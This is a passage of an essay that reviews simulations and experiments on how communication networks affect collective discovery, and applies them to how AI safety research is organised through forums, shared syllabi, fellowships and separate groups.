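4. The researchers repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has dropped the new method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

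The groups differed in who shared results with whom. In a cycle, each researcher shares results with two others, as if seated round a table and talking only to their neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is also in contact with everybody. In a fully connected group, everyone shares results with everyone else. Over 10,000 runs at each group size, cycles settled on the better method most often, wheels less often and fully connected groups least often. Fully connected groups were the fastest, followed by wheels and then cycles.

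Fully connected groups go wrong more often because a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. Zollman compared fully connected groups of six people with the most reliable arrangement for that size. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in the fully connected groups. When only one person was still using the new method, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. In a sparse network, some people don't see the disappointing results, so they keep testing the new method and can later persuade the others to return to it.

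The only permanent mistake groups in this model can make is to abandon a good new method. If the new method is worse, somebody keeps testing it until the group finds that out. For AI safety, the model therefore describes the risk of abandoning a promising line of research too early. It is less relevant to the risk that researchers keep using a popular method for years although it doesn't work.

### How hard the problem has to be

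In Zollman's simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so the simulated researchers had great difficulty telling which was better. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with many other settings and found that limiting contact between researchers helps only when the two methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers, and each collects little data before sharing it.

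For example, suppose ten researchers each run 1,000 trials per round. If the better method works 51% of the time, a cycle beats full connection by less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, the advantage disappears because almost any group can tell the methods apart.

Adding researchers has a similar effect. Rosenstock and colleagues kept Zollman's 50.1% but simulated 100 researchers. Researchers in a cycle found the better method in 100% of runs, and those in a fully connected group found it in 99.12%. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, and the fully connected group took 20.

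Rosenstock and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the cycle and the fully connected group in most of the settings they tried, and the cycle was slower. They also point to related models in which more contact makes a group more accurate when researchers often try methods they don't favour, or when some members push one view whatever the evidence. In a 2016 preprint, they called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, which is milder, they acknowledge two experiments and another model with results similar to Zollman's.

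Parts of AI safety may well meet the three conditions. A dozen people working on one theoretical question, with no experiment that clearly separates the rival answers, are much like Zollman's small groups. Hundreds of people testing refusals on the same public models are in a different position, because they can collect plenty of data and would soon notice a large difference. So even if everyone reads the same forum, the danger of dropping a good idea too early should vary widely between research areas.

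### Searching for an answer nobody has listed

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two known methods, but much research is a search among thousands of possibilities. Such a search is like a group of people trying to find the highest point of hilly ground in thick fog by stepping uphill. Someone who reaches the top of a small hill will stop there, even if there is a mountain nearby. If the walkers can all hear one another, they may gather on the first decent hill that anyone finds.

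In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a search of this kind. Groups in which people shared solutions only with close neighbours did worse at first than fully connected groups, but better in the long run. Mason and Watts got the opposite result with real people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 looked for the most rewarding spot on a map and shared what they found through different networks. The groups whose networks spread information fastest did best.

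In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave 144 students in Montpellier a harder search task. The students worked in 24 groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for an imaginary virus, using three ingredients at a time. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines of discovery. After the third step on either line, a student could get further only by combining ingredients from both.

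In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each attempt. In the other half, students worked in pairs for the first 36 attempts. After that, one member at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair. None of the 12 fully connected groups reached the third step on both lines. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined the two lines.

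The fully connected groups were ahead early, but on average they stopped improving on their best remedy after only 35 attempts. Once someone had done well on one line, the others copied it. Anyone who switched to the other line would have scored worse for a while, so nobody had much reason to try it.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the difference between the tasks. On the map, a person could jump to any spot, so one lucky guess could move the group off a small hill. In the remedy game, people had to discover the earlier ingredients before they could use a later one. Research partly resembles each task. A newcomer to AI safety can try out someone else's filter for dangerous requests in an afternoon, but a new theory of how AI systems form goals may look worse than the established ones for years before it produces anything.

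Separation didn't always produce variety in Montpellier. In three of the five partly connected groups that fell short, all three pairs happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met. The same could happen to three AI safety groups in different countries, and it would be more likely if they all started with the same list of promising directions.

Experienced people can also settle on an answer too early. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran eight contests with 180 data scientists, in groups of 10 or 20. In one contest, they predicted a large company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a model, from 16,384 possible combinations. Each contest had two groups with the same problem and the same starting models. One group saw its top four models on a leader board, while each person in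 the other group saw only the models of four neighbours.

After the first of 15 rounds, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better. By the end, the less connected groups had found a better model in all eight contests. In four of those, they had found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. People in both kinds of group tried new models equally often, but those in the less connected groups started from more varied models and so explored a wider range.

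However, the software made it hard to recover from an early choice. Simulated researchers who tried a worse model immediately went back to their previous one, so they couldn't work through worse models to reach a better one. Real researchers can accept a bad year for the sake of a better idea, if somebody will fund it.

### Copying and collaborating

The effect of a network also depends on how people learn from their contacts. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 people who each looked at three contacts before deciding what to do. When people copied the contact with the best solution, sparse networks did better in the long run, as Lazer and Friedman had found. When they copied the most common solution among their contacts, well-connected networks did better.

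Following the majority could help a group. If people wait to copy a solution until several of their contacts use it, one person's good early solution spreads slowly, and the others keep exploring in the meantime. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have behaved somewhat like this, since they were much more likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, also found circumstances in which conformity makes a group more reliable.

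People can also collaborate as well as copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 people with different skills. People who copied switched to a neighbour's better solution, while people who collaborated kept their own and learned which next steps their neighbours could see from it. Groups that only copied did better in a sparse network, and those that only collaborated did better when everyone was in contact.

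In groups where everyone was connected to everyone else and members mostly copied each other, the average member did better than if they had all worked alone, but the best solution anyone found was worse. Collaboration raised the best result above what people could reach alone, but only because they had different skills, and a neighbour with the same skill would have had nothing new to point out.

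Researchers on LessWrong both collaborate and copy one another. Dewi might post a plan for testing refusals in Javanese, and a reader who knows statistics might suggest a better way to choose the prompts. That kind of collaboration should help the field. But she might also drop the plan and copy whatever the most respected researchers are doing that month, which may narrow the field. Nobody has measured how much of each happens there.

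### A global forum without a score

A global forum is in some ways like the fully connected groups in the data science contests. Anyone can read any post, and the forum displays high-scoring posts most prominently, much as the leader board displayed the top four models. But the leader board ranked models by how accurate their predictions were, while the forum ranks posts by readers' votes.

This difference matters for all the results above, because in each case people could see how well an option worked. Zollman's doctors see whether patients recover, and the students in Montpellier saw how well each remedy worked. Even the simulated people who copied the majority first checked that the common solution scored higher than their own. AI safety researchers can get this kind of feedback on some questions, such as whether a filter stops a known attack, which they can find out within days. But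 nobody can yet check whether a training method would keep a far more capable system under control, and if it would not, researchers may find out too late.

*Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) is the closest study to this problem. It concerns teams whose members do separate parts of a larger task and can't easily tell what their own part is worth, like chefs in a busy kitchen. Members could still learn from their neighbours, because the neighbours' actions affected how the whole team did. The benefits were modest and depended on having a collective result to learn from. Researchers trying to prevent an AI catastrophe don't have such a result yet.

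When researchers have no score, they have to judge an idea by its arguments or by who supports it. A mistake could then spread quickly through a well-connected field, with no bad results to reveal it. But the lack of a score also weakens the case for keeping groups separate. When the pairs in Montpellier met, they gained from their different discoveries because everyone could see which remedies worked. If a group in Nairobi had the right answer to a question that nobody can test, researchers in Berkeley might not recognise that it was right.

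Opinions are also easier to count twice than data. Suppose Dewi thinks it equally likely that AGI will or won't arrive by 2035, and three colleagues tell her that it will. If each had separate evidence that doubled the odds, she should move to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three were repeating the same forecaster, she has only one such piece of evidence and should move to 2 to 1, or 67%. Double counting could easily happen in a field where many people say they defer to the same few forecasters.

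One LessWrong comment, *So, epistemically virtuous social graphs should contain no cycles?*, jokes that people who have a friend in common should avoid discussing anything important. More practically, it suggests that people always cite their sources. Dewi could then see that her three colleagues had read the same forecast. Citations wouldn't help her much if she had picked up the opinion from the general mood of a discussion, since there would be no source to name.

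### What a common syllabus changes

A syllabus shapes what researchers believe at the start, whereas a forum affects how they exchange ideas after they join. Zollman gave researchers random initial beliefs, so on average half of them initially favoured the new method. The chance that all ten members of a group would initially reject it was about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰).

Now suppose everyone first takes a course that leaves 80% of its graduates doubtful about the new method. The chance that all ten reject it rises to about 11% (0.8^10). If they all do, nobody ever tests it, and cutting contact between the researchers makes no difference because there are no results to share.

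A larger field is much less likely to reject the method unanimously. If each of 100 graduates has an 80% chance of rejecting it, the chance that they all do is practically zero. At 99%, it rises to about 37%. A common syllabus is therefore most dangerous on points that hardly any graduate thinks to question, and much less so where even a fifth of them remain unconvinced. BlueDot's required reading includes an attack on interpretability, so graduates will probably start out on both sides of that dispute. An approach missing from every reading list will have no graduates on its side unless some learn of it elsewhere.

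Hub fellowships resemble the visits in the Montpellier experiment in bringing people from separate places together for a while. But in the experiment, the pairs worked on their own for half the game before anyone travelled, visits went in both directions, and the visitors went home. Newcomers to AI safety usually do the common reading before a fellowship, so they have less of their own to contribute when they arrive. They also travel mostly towards the hubs and often stay there, so their old colleagues learn less from the trip. A researcher from Berkeley who spent three months with a group in Nairobi or Goiânia would be closer to what Derex and Boyd tested.

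### What separation costs

Groups that don't talk to one another will sometimes do the same work twice. Suppose five groups in different countries each spend six months building a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests in languages with little training data. Together they spend thirty months on work that one group could have shared after six. Some of this repetition is useful, because five teams that reach the same result independently provide better evidence than one. But a small field can't repeat everything, and researchers who know about earlier work can choose which results are worth repeating.

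Slow correction may do more harm than a slightly higher risk of error. In the simulation with 100 researchers, the fully connected group needed 20 rounds and the cycle needed 1,977. If each round took a month, the first group would finish in less than two years and the second in about 165. The extra time would gain the cycle less than one additional success in every hundred attempts. Zollman recommends connected groups where speed matters more than accuracy. People who expect AGI in the early 2030s, as the leaders at the summit did, have little time for a slow method, but someone who expects it in sixty years could reasonably value reliability more.

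Distrust can slow researchers' learning even when they are in contact. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) describes simulations similar to Zollman's in which researchers gave less weight to their neighbours' evidence and took longer to reach the truth. A group outside the hubs that discounted every result from Anthropic or Google DeepMind because of who produced it would protect itself from some biased claims, but it would also learn later about real flaws in the models its own country uses.

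A small, isolated group may keep a mistake for years because nobody nearby knows enough to spot it. The people who helped beginners at the early Budapest retreat, for example, would have had trouble correcting their own misunderstandings without outside help. Isolated groups can also lose knowledge when a few people leave. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes this danger in hunter-gatherer societies, where separate groups may develop different knowledge, but extreme isolation cuts them off from new ideas and weakens their collective memory. Written papers make such losses less likely in research, though practical skill at running experiments is harder to write down.

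In several simulations, populations did best somewhere between isolation and constant contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that populations accumulated the most culture when they were moderately fragmented. In a more recent simulation, *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff was also highest when people had a moderate number of contacts. The best amount of contact depends on the task, so we can't work out from these results how many forums or fellowships AI safety should have.

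Researchers can also keep some variety while staying in contact. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend including some stubborn or exploratory people who keep investigating an unpopular method, and requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that well-connected people should first collaborate on their different ideas and only later copy the best one.

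AI safety programmes already do a little of this. BlueDot has had participants vote on statements before discussing them, and MATS accepts some mentors whose proposals its advisors disagree about. A funder could go further and pay a group in Nairobi to spend two years on an approach that most forum readers have dismissed, while its members keep reading the forum and posting their results there.
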